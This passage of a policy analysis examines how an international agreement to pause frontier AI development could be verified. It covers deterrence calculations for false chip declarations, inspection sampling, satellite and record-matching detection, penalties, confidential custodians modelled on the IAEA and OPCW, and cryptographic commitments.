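If a state gains 10 from an undetected lie (G) and loses 40 if caught (L), the expected value of lying is negative once the chance of detection exceeds 10/50, or 20%. At a 10% chance of detection, the lie is worth 9 − 4 = 5. At 30% it is worth 7 − 12 = −5, and a state that calculates this way tells the truth. A verifier that would catch only one lie in four can therefore deter this state.

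Monitoring can deter a lie without reliably stopping one. In the pause that Gan models, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides keep the agreement, 3.2 if it secretly breaks out and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. The gain from cheating (G) is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught (L) is 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter. But if a leader miscalculated and tried anyway, the breakout would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

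The formula also assumes that a liar who is caught loses what it gained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for companies, in which a firm obeys a rule if obeying costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty and other losses. In this version, a firm that breaks the rule keeps what it saved even if an auditor catches it. With the same numbers, the chance of detection needed to deter a lie rises from 20% to 10/40, or 25%. Similarly, a state that had already finished a forbidden training run would still have the model if its chips were taken away.

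False alarms weaken deterrence too, and a verifier that was as likely to accuse honest states as liars would not deter lying at all. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models in which an inspector may accuse an honest party or miss a guilty one. Suppose the verifier wrongly accuses an honest state 5% of the time, and the state loses the full 40 when accused. An honest state then expects to lose 2, so lying is the better choice until the chance of detection reaches (10 + 2)/50, or 24%. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, the threshold would be 36%.

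### When the prize seems decisive

A leader who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others has a very large G. With the penalty fixed at 40, the detection chance needed to deter a lie climbs quickly:

| Gain from a successful lie (G) | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 160 | 80% |
| 760 | 95% |
| 3,960 | 99% |

If a verifier has only a 20% chance of catching a lie, the penalty would need to be four times as large as the gain to deter lying. Other countries can punish a great power only so much, and there is no obvious limit to the gain its leaders may imagine. Those leaders may also expect that success would protect them from punishment. A government that suspects its rival of cheating will also count avoiding defeat as part of the gain, so fear can increase the incentive to lie just as ambition does.

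Gan's model suggests that an agreement can hold even when the stakes are large. If controlling AI were worth ten times as much as in the example, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 32% to 66%, and it would never pass 70% however valuable control became. The needed chance levels off because Gan assumes that a race is more likely than a pause to end in catastrophe, which would destroy the prize, so a bigger prize also gives each side more to lose if the agreement fails. But how quickly a cheater could win may matter more than the size of the prize, because this result holds only if the other side finds out in time to respond. Gan finds that no finite amount of monitoring is enough between equals if the cheater would be decisively ahead as soon as it advanced.

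Fear of AI itself, by contrast, weakens the incentive to cheat. Gan's example assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If leaders put that risk at 34%, a successful breakout would be worth no more to them than the agreement, and they would have no reason to cheat even if they were sure of not being caught.

Governments' beliefs are hard to establish. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which suggests a modest G. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American policy as an attempt to push China back and propel the United States towards AGI, which suggests a larger G. The gain may also be rising for both countries. Lohn (2026) testified that China had limited motives to steal AI until recently, but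 that leading models are starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. All three sources are American, and a government planning to cheat would want outsiders to think it cared little about winning.

### Visiting the sites on the list

Inspectors can check the correctness of a declaration by visiting some of the declared sites at random. If a fraction f of the sites have false entries, the chance that n visits include at least one of them is

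1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 5% of the entries are false. Each visit then has a 95% chance of checking a true entry, and the chance that all 45 visits do so is 0.95^45, or about 10%. The inspectors therefore have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry.

For a short list, the formula slightly understates the chance of finding at least one false entry, because inspectors wouldn't visit the same site twice. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) compares this kind of inspection to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, and notes that nuclear safeguards rely on the same principle. If ten of 200 listed sites were false, 45 visits would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors may also miss a false entry at a site they visit. If they recognised only 80% of false entries, their chance with a long list would fall from 90%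 to 84%.

Deterrence takes far fewer visits than confidence does:

| Share of sites that are false | Visits for a 20% chance of finding one | Visits for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 22 |
| 5% | 5 | 45 |
| 1% | 23 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 224 | 2,302 |

Five visits would deter the state with a G of 10 and an L of 40 from falsifying its declarations for 5% of its sites. But if it put all its undeclared chips in one site out of 1,000, the same five visits would have only a 0.5% chance of finding them. Inspectors could respond by visiting large sites more often. They should judge size by a building's electrical capacity rather than its declared number of chips, since a site that understates its chips will seem smaller than it is.

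For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors at the site check a random sample of serial numbers against export reports, a map of the racks, and the site's shipping and receiving logs. The logs are especially useful because they could reveal chips that arrived but were not declared.

The timing of visits also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a Cold War model in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the other side can count them. If a treaty allowed four visits a year and the inspectors used them all by June, the owner could cheat for the next six months without risking an inspection. Inspectors can avoid this by keeping a visit in reserve. Repeated inspections also help, because a false entry has to go undetected in every round. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who has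 a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one yearly audit and a 69% chance over three. Later audits would do less to deter a state that needed its hidden chips for only a few months.

None of this helps find sites missing from the list, because the 5% in the formula is 5% of the declared sites. Inspectors could visit every declared site and still have no chance of finding one that the declarer left out. To find omitted sites, they would need to start from a list that the declarer did not write, such as a utility's largest customers or buildings that look like data centres in satellite images.

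### Looking for sites off the list

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate what share of the world's AI chips such a search could start from. About 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (counted in H100-equivalents), or 78%, can be traced to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The facilities that Epoch AI has located house only about 15% of the total, or roughly 3 million.

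The gap between 78% and 15% is less alarming than it seems, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, using public sources. Most of the chips it hasn't located are probably in ordinary commercial data centres. A verifier that knows who owns a chip can also ask the owner where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit seems too low, because a known owner could also hide chips within the uncertainty about its total.

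Physical searches depend heavily on the size of the site:

| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 megawatts | Very large, and often the subject of news reports |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually heavy cooling equipment for its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much like a hospital or a large hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small enough to fit in a 12-metre container |

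Satellite detection becomes less reliable for data centres below roughly 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from one test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do much better. Scher and colleagues independently suggest that agencies could probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But if a state tries to disguise a site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

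A verifier could visit the data centres above 10 megawatts, which one estimate puts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. It could hardly visit the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, let alone the millions of other businesses that use that much electricity.

How much this matters depends on what the treaty forbids. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, four proposals set a limit on training, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would reach 10^24 in about three days but would need eight years to reach 10^27. Satellites might therefore be almost enough to police the loosest limit but would be nearly useless for the strictest. Even a loose limit would probably have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

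### Matching records, and people who talk

Comparing sellers' reports with buyers' can reveal missing chips even if no one has found the building that holds them, much as tax authorities check wages by comparing employers' reports with employees'. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would provide more records to compare, because the sending and receiving states would both have to arrange the routing, custody and receipt of each international shipment with the treaty's technical body. Customs records can already be used this way, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how they could help identify countries that chips are smuggled through.

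Matching a manufacturer's records against a buyer's works best when the two have no reason to tell the same lie. An American manufacturer and a Chinese buyer are fairly independent, but a Chinese manufacturer and a Chinese cloud company could both receive instructions from the same government. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so records from one company outside both the United States and mainland China would cover most of the supply. Inspectors can still lose track of chips between the manufacturer and the final buyer. American rules require exporters to trace their customers down the supply chain, but the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, finds that enforcement is still patchy for resellers and distributors.

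People who know about a hidden site could also reveal it. Suppose each has a 1% chance each year of telling a foreign government. With 23 people, the chance that at least one talks within a year is just over 20%, enough to deter the state in the first example. With 100 people it is 63%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is generous, since a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest checks to set up, because they need no new technology, but they can't say how well either would work, which depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

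To improve those odds, the draft treaty would require members to offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit, and to promise not to retaliate. Informants could be suppliers or contractors as well as employees. A state that was lying about its chips would presumably break its promise not to retaliate too, so the offer of asylum would protect informants better than the promise.

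Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If satellites, sales records and insiders each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a lie, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 27%. But these chances are unlikely to be independent for small sites, which are harder to see from above, need fewer purchases and have fewer staff.

### Lies that fit inside the margin of error

Even with good records, a verifier can only estimate a country's chip holdings, so a false declaration may still be close to the estimate. Suppose a country holds a million H100s, and a verifier's estimate is within 150,000 of the true number 90% of the time. To avoid accusing honest states, the verifier challenges only declarations that are more than 150,000 below its estimate. If its errors are normally distributed, it will wrongly challenge a true declaration 5% of the time. It will challenge a declaration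 that is 50,000 too low only 14% of the time, and one that is 150,000 too low half the time.

With that 5% false-alarm rate, lying is worthwhile for the state in the first example until the chance of detection reaches 24%. On these figures, the state could leave out about 86,000 chips before reaching that point, assuming it gains the same amount however many it hides. If the verifier could instead estimate the total to within 50,000 chips, and lowered its threshold for challenging a declaration to match, the state could omit fewer than 30,000 before lying stopped being worthwhile. Even that many would be far more than it needed to break the draft treaty's training limit.

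In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to a verified pause. A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median in the scenario is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The group stresses that its members disagreed about the estimate and that further work could improve it considerably. American officials might also have strong suspicions long before they had unambiguous evidence.

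### Why waiting makes the count harder

If the margin of error is a fixed percentage, the number of chips within it grows with the stock. With 20 million chips, a 1% margin is 200,000 chips. If sales kept growing at their recent rate, the stock would be about six times as large in two years, and a 1% margin would be 1.2 million chips. Meanwhile, old chips change owners, companies close, and the people who remember a delivery change jobs.

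Chip ownership may also spread. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips will become much harder to control if they keep going to many small owners instead of a few easily tracked hyperscalers. It recommends that governments start identifying chip stocks now and limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power through the cloud instead. This would make the count more accurate but would give the hyperscalers even more of the market. A long negotiation also gives advance warning to any state that wants to divert chips.

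After signing, monitoring also has to get faster as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, a country that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. A country that did so two years later, with more chips, would need less than six. At the start, monitoring that took an average of 31 months to find a secret programme would be enough to deter one, because there would be a fair chance of finding the programme much sooner. After two years, the average detection time would have to fall to about 15 months.

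Governments could count AI chips now and install verification equipment later, because most of that equipment would monitor chips whose location the verifier already knows. The best argument for waiting is that verification technology is immature, though Harack and colleagues think that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

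### Penalties and rewards a great power would believe

So far L has been fixed at 40, but deterrence depends on the penalty a state expects to suffer. If the state thinks other countries will carry out their threat only one time in four, the expected penalty falls from 40 to 10, and the chance of detection needed to deter lying rises from 20% to 50%.

The draft treaty relies on familiar penalties such as economic sanctions and visa bans. These could deter a small country that the United States and China had agreed to punish, but they are much less credible against the United States or China. Those two countries would be the original members of the treaty's Executive Council, each with a veto. Inspecting a suspected site would require the council's consensus, so each could block an inspection of itself, and any punishment would have to come from the other acting alone.

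Sanctions on great powers have a poor record. Western governments threatened Russia with severe sanctions if it invaded Ukraine, but it invaded anyway in 2022. They then froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, which did not end the war. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China responded with tariffs of 125% and restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. About a month later they agreed to suspend most of the increases, because neither could bear the damage for long. A state that expected a similar truce might accept sanctions as a temporary loss.

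A continued supply of chips may be a better incentive, because a state that depends on foreign chips needs new ones every year. This works only if the supply depends on honesty, since a government has nothing to lose by lying if it expects to lose access anyway or to keep it whatever it does. CSIS describes the purpose of American export controls as widening the gap in computing power, so an American offer to supply China for as long as it tells the truth would be hard to believe. China also seems unwilling to rely on such an offer. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that American sales of H200 chips help Chinese companies in the short term but do not appear to be changing China's drive to make its own. As Chinese chips improve, the threat of a cut-off will lose force. The United States designs most of the world's AI chips, so a cut-off could hardly be used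 against it, though China could threaten to withhold rare earths.

Restricting chip supply is probably the strongest way to put pressure on most other countries. Malaysia or Norway could not replace Nvidia's chips with its own, and a data centre without new chips soon falls behind.

Cutting off market access has similar limits as a penalty. Losing American or European customers would seriously hurt a cloud company in a small country. The United States and China have less AI trade left to cut off, since developers such as OpenAI don't offer their models in mainland China. A threat to wider trade would be a stronger deterrent, but after the tariffs of 2025 both governments know how quickly carrying it out could hurt them too.

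Under reciprocal inspection, each side admits inspectors for as long as the other does, so a country that refuses them also loses its view of its rival. Each government can easily carry out this threat on its own, without a court or council, but the penalty is mild. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Russia did not resume inspections before the treaty expired in February 2026. Reciprocity works on a state that wants to know what its rival is doing, but it may not deter one that is about to break out of the agreement or can learn enough from company accounts and satellites.

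The most credible threat against a great power is probably that the other side will stop complying too. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prohibited, and left the treaty in 2019. A response that took five years would be far too slow for AI. In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme because this recovers strategic value worth 1.2 at an additional cost of 0.8. Gan assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race. If the countries thought the risk was above about 53%, the honest one would do better to keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The governments most afraid of AI, which may be the ones that most want a treaty, would therefore find it hardest to threaten to abandon one.

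A verifier may prefer not to find a violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* includes a case in which a detected violation leaves both sides worse off than if no violation had occurred. A government that would have to respond to a lie by restarting an AI race has some reason to treat ambiguous evidence as an accounting error. Smaller penalties, such as more frequent inspections, would be easier to impose, so they might deter small lies better than a threat to end the agreement.

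Some discrepancies will be accounting errors, like the American negotiators' low estimate of their own launchers and bombers during SALT II. Chips are more numerous than bombers and change hands more often. A grace period would let states correct their first declarations without penalty, which makes false alarms less damaging and gives an official who discovers a mistake a reason to report it. It would excuse only the error in the declaration, whereas an amnesty for smuggled chips would excuse how the holder got them.

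States should be able to correct their declarations without penalty only until a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after the first filing, and never for a site that the verifier has already asked about. If a state could wait until inspectors challenged an entry and then correct it without penalty, L would be zero and lying would always be worth trying. Syria kept amending its chemical weapons declaration, mostly under pressure from inspectors. Corrections would also help show whether errors were honest, because honest mistakes should be split roughly evenly between overcounts and undercounts. If ten sites needed correcting and all had reported too few chips, the chance of that happening by accident would be about one in a thousand, unless a shared counting error, such as leaving out spares, had lowered every count.

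## Submitting declarations confidentially to a neutral custodian

A state with accurate figures may not want its rivals to see them. It could instead give the figures to a custodian, a body trusted to receive declarations in confidence and release only what the parties have agreed. Arms inspectorates have held governments' secrets for decades, but they differ in how much they share with other governments.

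### What existing inspectorates pass on

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, passes on the least information. Under its standard safeguards agreements, it may not give any state what it has learned while checking another. It may show its Board of Governors specific details, but only as far as its work requires, and it can publish summaries only if the Board and the states concerned agree. The agency received about 700,000 accounting entries a year, according to a paper on its methods (IAEA, 2014). It keeps them on a separate network, and staff can open a file only if their duties require it. The main gap in confidentiality is the Board, whose 35 member states usually include the United States, Russia and China, so a detail that reaches the Board also reaches rivals.

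The secrecy rules of the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, protect declarations mostly from the public. Under the policy of the OPCW (2017), each state assigns what it submits one of three secrecy levels, based on how much damage a leak would do. Nobody can lower the level without the state's written consent. The level governs how readers must handle a declaration, not who receives it. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* says that members routinely receive one another's declarations, so a rival would read a chip declaration filed under these rules. Some commercial details are better protected. A chemical plant can keep its customer list and the quantities it sold to each customer on site, where inspectors read them during a visit without taking them away.

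New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, had no custodian, so twice a year the two countries sent the numbers, types and locations of their missiles and bombers directly to each other. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* let either side publish the main totals, but prohibited publishing geographic coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams unless both agreed. When the exchanges began, Kristensen worried in *New START Data Exchange* that the public would learn less than under START I, whose detailed lists the United States had released on request. Both governments did publish the totals, and NTI's *New START Treaty* records that they released new ones on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

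A chip treaty could follow New START by publishing totals and keeping serial numbers and addresses from the public. New START is a poor model for keeping information from a rival, however, because the United States and Russia gave each other such details. They could accept that partly because satellites had already found most of the bases. A state would lose far more if a rival learned the address of a secret intelligence data centre. Of the three systems, only the IAEA's rules come close to what a state with such a site would need.

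### One declaration, from filing to release

The IAEA and the OPCW receive declarations from governments, which first collect the figures from companies. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, a guide to the chemical weapons rules, explains that each state decides how to collect them. For chips, it would be safer for the hyperscaler with 20,000 H100s in Norway to send the same list to the Norwegian regulator and the custodian. The Norwegian government then could not change the numbers without the company noticing. Nvidia, the building's owner and the tenant would also each file what they know.

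Few of the custodian's own staff would need to see all of this. One possible division is:

| Information | Who files it | Who at the custodian reads it | What other governments receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip types and quantities | Owner, manufacturer | Accounting staff | A national total, once a year |
| Serial numbers | Owner, manufacturer | Staff who match records | Nothing |
| Addresses | Owner, host | Staff who plan inspections | Nothing |
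| Tenant and type of use | Host, tenant | Staff who check the treaty's limits | Whether Norway kept to the limits |

The accounting staff could work with a code for each site and never learn the address. The OPCW similarly stores information, as far as possible, in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

Suppose the hyperscaler lists only 15,000 chips. Nvidia's filing contains 20,000 serial numbers for that customer, so 5,000 have no match. The custodian would ask the company about them, and might learn that it had sold them or moved them to Sweden. It would then look for the same 5,000 numbers in the buyer's filing or in Sweden's. The IAEA does a version of this, called "transit matching", in which it compares what one state reports sending with what another reports receiving. It also checks a state's declared stock of depleted uranium against its own directory of radiotherapy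 centres, because some radiotherapy machines use the material as shielding.

A custodian could also notice the same serial number in two countries' declarations, which might mean someone was moving chips to wherever inspectors were due. Neither country could find this alone, because each would see only its own list. Smuggled chips are a harder case. If Nvidia's records show that a chip went to a distributor in Malaysia and a Chinese company declares it, the custodian has accounted for the chip but also has evidence of a crime. If the custodian kept that evidence secret, other holders would be more willing to declare, but the US Congress might reject a system that hid smugglers from American prosecutors. The treaty would have to settle how to handle such cases beforehand, probably with an amnesty.

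### Totals that give away more than they should

A published total may reveal a single company's holdings. If the hyperscaler owned nearly every AI chip in Norway, the Norwegian total would be close to its own count. This can also happen with several owners. Suppose three companies in a country hold 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 chips, and the custodian publishes the total of a million. The second company can subtract its own 300,000 and learn that the largest has at most 700,000, which is 17% above the true number. If it also knows that the smallest has between 80,000 and 120,000, it can work out that the largest has between 580,000 and 620,000, which is within about 3% of the true number.

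Government statisticians have long dealt with this problem, and one common rule is to withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within a set percentage, such as 10% or 20%. Under a 20% rule, the custodian would have to withhold the total in this example and combine the country with its neighbours. That would protect the companies but be of little use to a government that wanted to know how many chips that country had.

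The custodian could instead release only a judgement, without any numbers. Every year the IAEA issues a conclusion for each state on whether it has found signs of a breach. A conclusion reveals very little, but other governments have to trust it, and powerful ones may not. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. An agreement between the United States and China would probably need totals as well as conclusions, so that each side could check the totals against its own intelligence.

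### When the numbers disagree or the files leak

If the hyperscaler can't explain its missing 5,000 chips, the custodian has to decide whom to tell. The IAEA always approaches the state concerned first, and may then send a letter asking for clarification or inspect a site. It reports that this resolves most concerns raised by outside tips. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, argues that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules, because it reveals how common cheating is and makes each violation look more threatening to other states.

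Confidentiality can also hide breaches, and the OPCW forbids states to use it that way. Its director must seek a state's written consent before releasing classified information about that state outside the organisation, but the state may not withhold consent to escape its obligations, and the member states make the final decision. A chip treaty should go further and set a deadline. If the custodian received no satisfactory explanation for a gap within, say, 30 days, it would have to tell the other parties its size and the country involved, but not the addresses or serial numbers. This duty matters particularly under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, where the United States and China could each block an inspection. Without it, the custodian might know about a gap that it could neither investigate nor report.

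OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the organisation must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read confidential information about it. If a state alleges a leak, the director must investigate and can suspend a suspect during the inquiry. The director can also discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation. But the OPCW accepts no liability for what its staff disclose, so a company whose secrets were leaked would receive no compensation from it.

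In May 2019, an internal assessment by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons of a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma appeared online. An inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former officials had violated their confidentiality obligations, but the document had already been public for almost nine months, and no penalty could make it secret again. Five years of enforced confidentiality should be enough for most chip counts, which become less sensitive as the chips age, but would be too short for the address of an intelligence site that may operate for decades.

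### Whether secrecy brings out more information

The best evidence that confidentiality encourages disclosure comes from a study of the IAEA. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) collected new data on the intelligence that governments gave the agency about other countries' nuclear activities. After the agency got better at protecting this intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

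Carnegie and Carson argue that a government often wants to expose a violation but fears what others will do with the details. A target that learns how a spy agency found its secret plant can hide the next one better. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, an early version of the theory, they call this a disclosure dilemma. In 1978, for instance, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear programme, but didn't publish them. Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations should sometimes keep the intelligence they receive confidential instead of passing it on. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers sharing intelligence with such organisations critical to verification, despite the risks to both spy agencies and inspectorates.

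This is only indirect evidence about chip declarations, because a government that reports on a rival usually wants the truth to come out, but one that reports on itself may not. The timing also complicates the result. The IAEA's Board approved both the agency's confidentiality regime and much wider inspection rules in 1997, and either could have made governments more willing to share what they knew or deterred would-be proliferators from building new plants.

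One of Carnegie and Carson's examples is closer to a declaration. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped clear it. A country with a good case may look guilty because it is protecting commercial secrets, and a trusted custodian could help such a country. But this is only one trade dispute, and Canada was answering an accusation rather than making a routine declaration.

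Evidence from tax returns suggests that publishing declarations can make them more truthful. Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen (2015), in *Taxes on the Internet*, studied Norway's decision in 2001 to let anyone look up other people's taxable income online. Business owners in areas where the figures had previously been hard to find then reported about 3% more income, presumably because neighbours could now spot a suspiciously low figure. Publishing incomes didn't expose taxpayers to military attack, so the finding is weak evidence about military sites. It is more relevant to commercial chips, where landlords, suppliers and former employees might recognise a false public number. That favours publishing as much as companies can tolerate and submitting only the rest to the custodian.

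### What AI companies already let outsiders see

Some AI companies have given outsiders access to information much more sensitive than chip counts. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators examine confidential information about their models and safeguards. The evaluators included METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, and broadly agreed. It relied partly on unpublished material, so readers had to trust its judgement of evidence they couldn't check. They would have to trust a chip custodian in the same way when it reported on serial numbers and invoices.

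Leading companies will let a trusted outsider read some of their secrets and publish a judgement based on them. In 2021, by contrast, several chipmakers withheld customer data from the US Commerce Department. However, the companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, with Western organisations they already knew. None of the evaluators works for a rival government or is compiling a register that could lead to a limit on the company's chips. So although the agreements are good evidence of what companies would show a trusted auditor, they provide almost no evidence of what companies would show an office that included Chinese officials.

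### Who could hold the files

Four kinds of body could do the job, each with a different weakness:

| Custodian | Neutrality | Security against state hackers | Exposure to courts and information requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Little, in a rival's eyes | A theft exposes only one country | High |
| US–Chinese secretariat | Balanced, but not independent | Both governments have people inside | Low, if the treaty grants immunity |
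| International agency | The best available | A single target holds everything | Low |
| Private auditor | Depends on who pays | Varies with the firm | High |

A national regulator would be the quickest to set up. The United States already has a model in its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the information that American nuclear companies supply for the IAEA. A company that wants special protection for part of a document must identify that part and give reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with inspectors. American law also lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential business information, and a 2019 Supreme Court decision made it easier for them to do so. But that law doesn't entitle an agency to withhold anything from Congress, and a court can still order it to produce documents.

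The hacking risk is serious. In January 2024, intruders broke into the online system that American chemical plants had used to report their dangerous chemicals and security plans to the government. The agency responsible found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but it warned the plants that their information might have been copied. Distrust is the bigger problem with a national regulator, because neither China nor the United States would have reason to believe a total added up by the other's regulator.

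Argentina and Brazil solved that problem with a joint agency. Both had run secret nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a common inspectorate, ABACC, in which Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. It has lasted 35 years, but the two countries had already reconciled when they founded it, and the IAEA also inspects their plants. A US–Chinese secretariat would draw much of its staff from the two countries' civil services, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Each government should assume that its rival could read anything the rival's nationals in the office could read. A joint secretariat would therefore suit figures that both sides would be willing to exchange directly, but not the addresses of secret sites.

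An international agency is the most neutral option, and treaties usually protect its archives from courts and police. It would also be an obvious target for spies. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their car held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. Governments that have been inspected also remember how American intelligence used the inspections in Iraq. In 2021 Iran's Permanent Mission sent the IAEA a note quoting the IAEA's own confidentiality rules. The agency would also depend on national spy services for tips about hidden sites, and Carnegie and Carson point out that governments gain influence by choosing what to pass on. The United States would probably supply many of the tips, so China would suspect that Washington was choosing which Chinese sites to inspect.

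Companies would probably prefer a private auditor, since they already show auditors their books. But an audit firm operating in both the United States and China has to obey both governments. When American regulators asked the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms for their papers on suspected frauds, the affiliates refused, saying Chinese secrecy law prohibited it. In 2014 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered a six-month ban for four of them. They settled the following year, but American inspectors didn't get full access to such audits until 2022. Accountants who had this much trouble with ordinary company accounts would be unlikely to settle a dispute over undeclared AI chips.

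The best arrangement is probably to split the records between national regulators and an international agency. The regulators would collect everything, and the agency would receive only the chip types, quantities and serial numbers it needs for matching. The addresses of the most sensitive sites would stay in each country's capital, where the agency's staff could read them before an inspection. The IAEA already accepts this for especially sensitive plant designs, which its inspectors can examine in the country concerned without taking copies away. Someone who hacked the agency would then get a detailed inventory but no list of secret sites to target. However, a government could alter the addresses before the agency's staff read them, unless it had already sealed them cryptographically.

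### Why a confidential filing can still be false

Confidentiality removes one reason to lie and leaves the others alone. The calculation used earlier shows how much this is worth. There, G was the gain from a successful lie, L the loss if the verifier caught it, and *p* the chance of detection. Now let *c* be the harm a state suffers when it tells the truth and a rival learns its secrets. If a false declaration would protect those secrets, lying pays when

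*p* < (G + *c*)/(G + L)

Suppose L is 40, and *c* is 10 if the rival reads the declaration. A custodian with a one in ten chance of leaking reduces the expected harm to 1. The chance of detection needed to deter a lie is then:

| Gain from a successful lie (G) | Rival reads the declaration (*c* = 10) | Custodian that may leak (*c* = 1) | Perfect secrecy (*c* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 20% |
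| 160 | 85% | 80.5% | 80% |

Even a leaky custodian nearly halves the detection needed to deter cheating by a state with little to gain from it, but makes hardly any difference for a state that sees hidden chips as a route to dominance. Such a state might even prefer a custodian, because its rivals' analysts, who may know more about its industry than any international official, would never see its declaration.

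A custodian also raises the chance of detection, because it can compare records that no rival would be allowed to see. The United States will not give China Nvidia's customer list, and China will not give the United States a register of its data centres, but a custodian with both could match them by serial number. This is an advantage over a direct exchange of totals, in which each side could check the other's figure only against its own intelligence.

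Matching records works only if both the buyer and the seller report the sale. In 2003 Iran admitted that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA. China had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no duty to report the sale, so the agency had no Chinese record to check against Iran's declarations. For chips made and sold within China, the buyer's and seller's filings would not be independent, so the custodian would need evidence from outside the country, such as foreign suppliers' records of memory and chip-making equipment sold to the Chinese manufacturer.

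## Cryptographic ways to declare without revealing

Custodians have to read the declarations they receive, so they can leak them. A firm or state can delay that risk by sealing its declaration cryptographically. The seal prevents the declarer from changing the declaration and keeps everyone else from reading it until it is unsealed.

### Sealing one record

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that commits someone to a statement without revealing it. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length, usually 256 bits (64 hexadecimal characters). The same message always gives the same hash, but changing one character of the message gives a completely different hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the message from its hash or to find two messages with the same hash.

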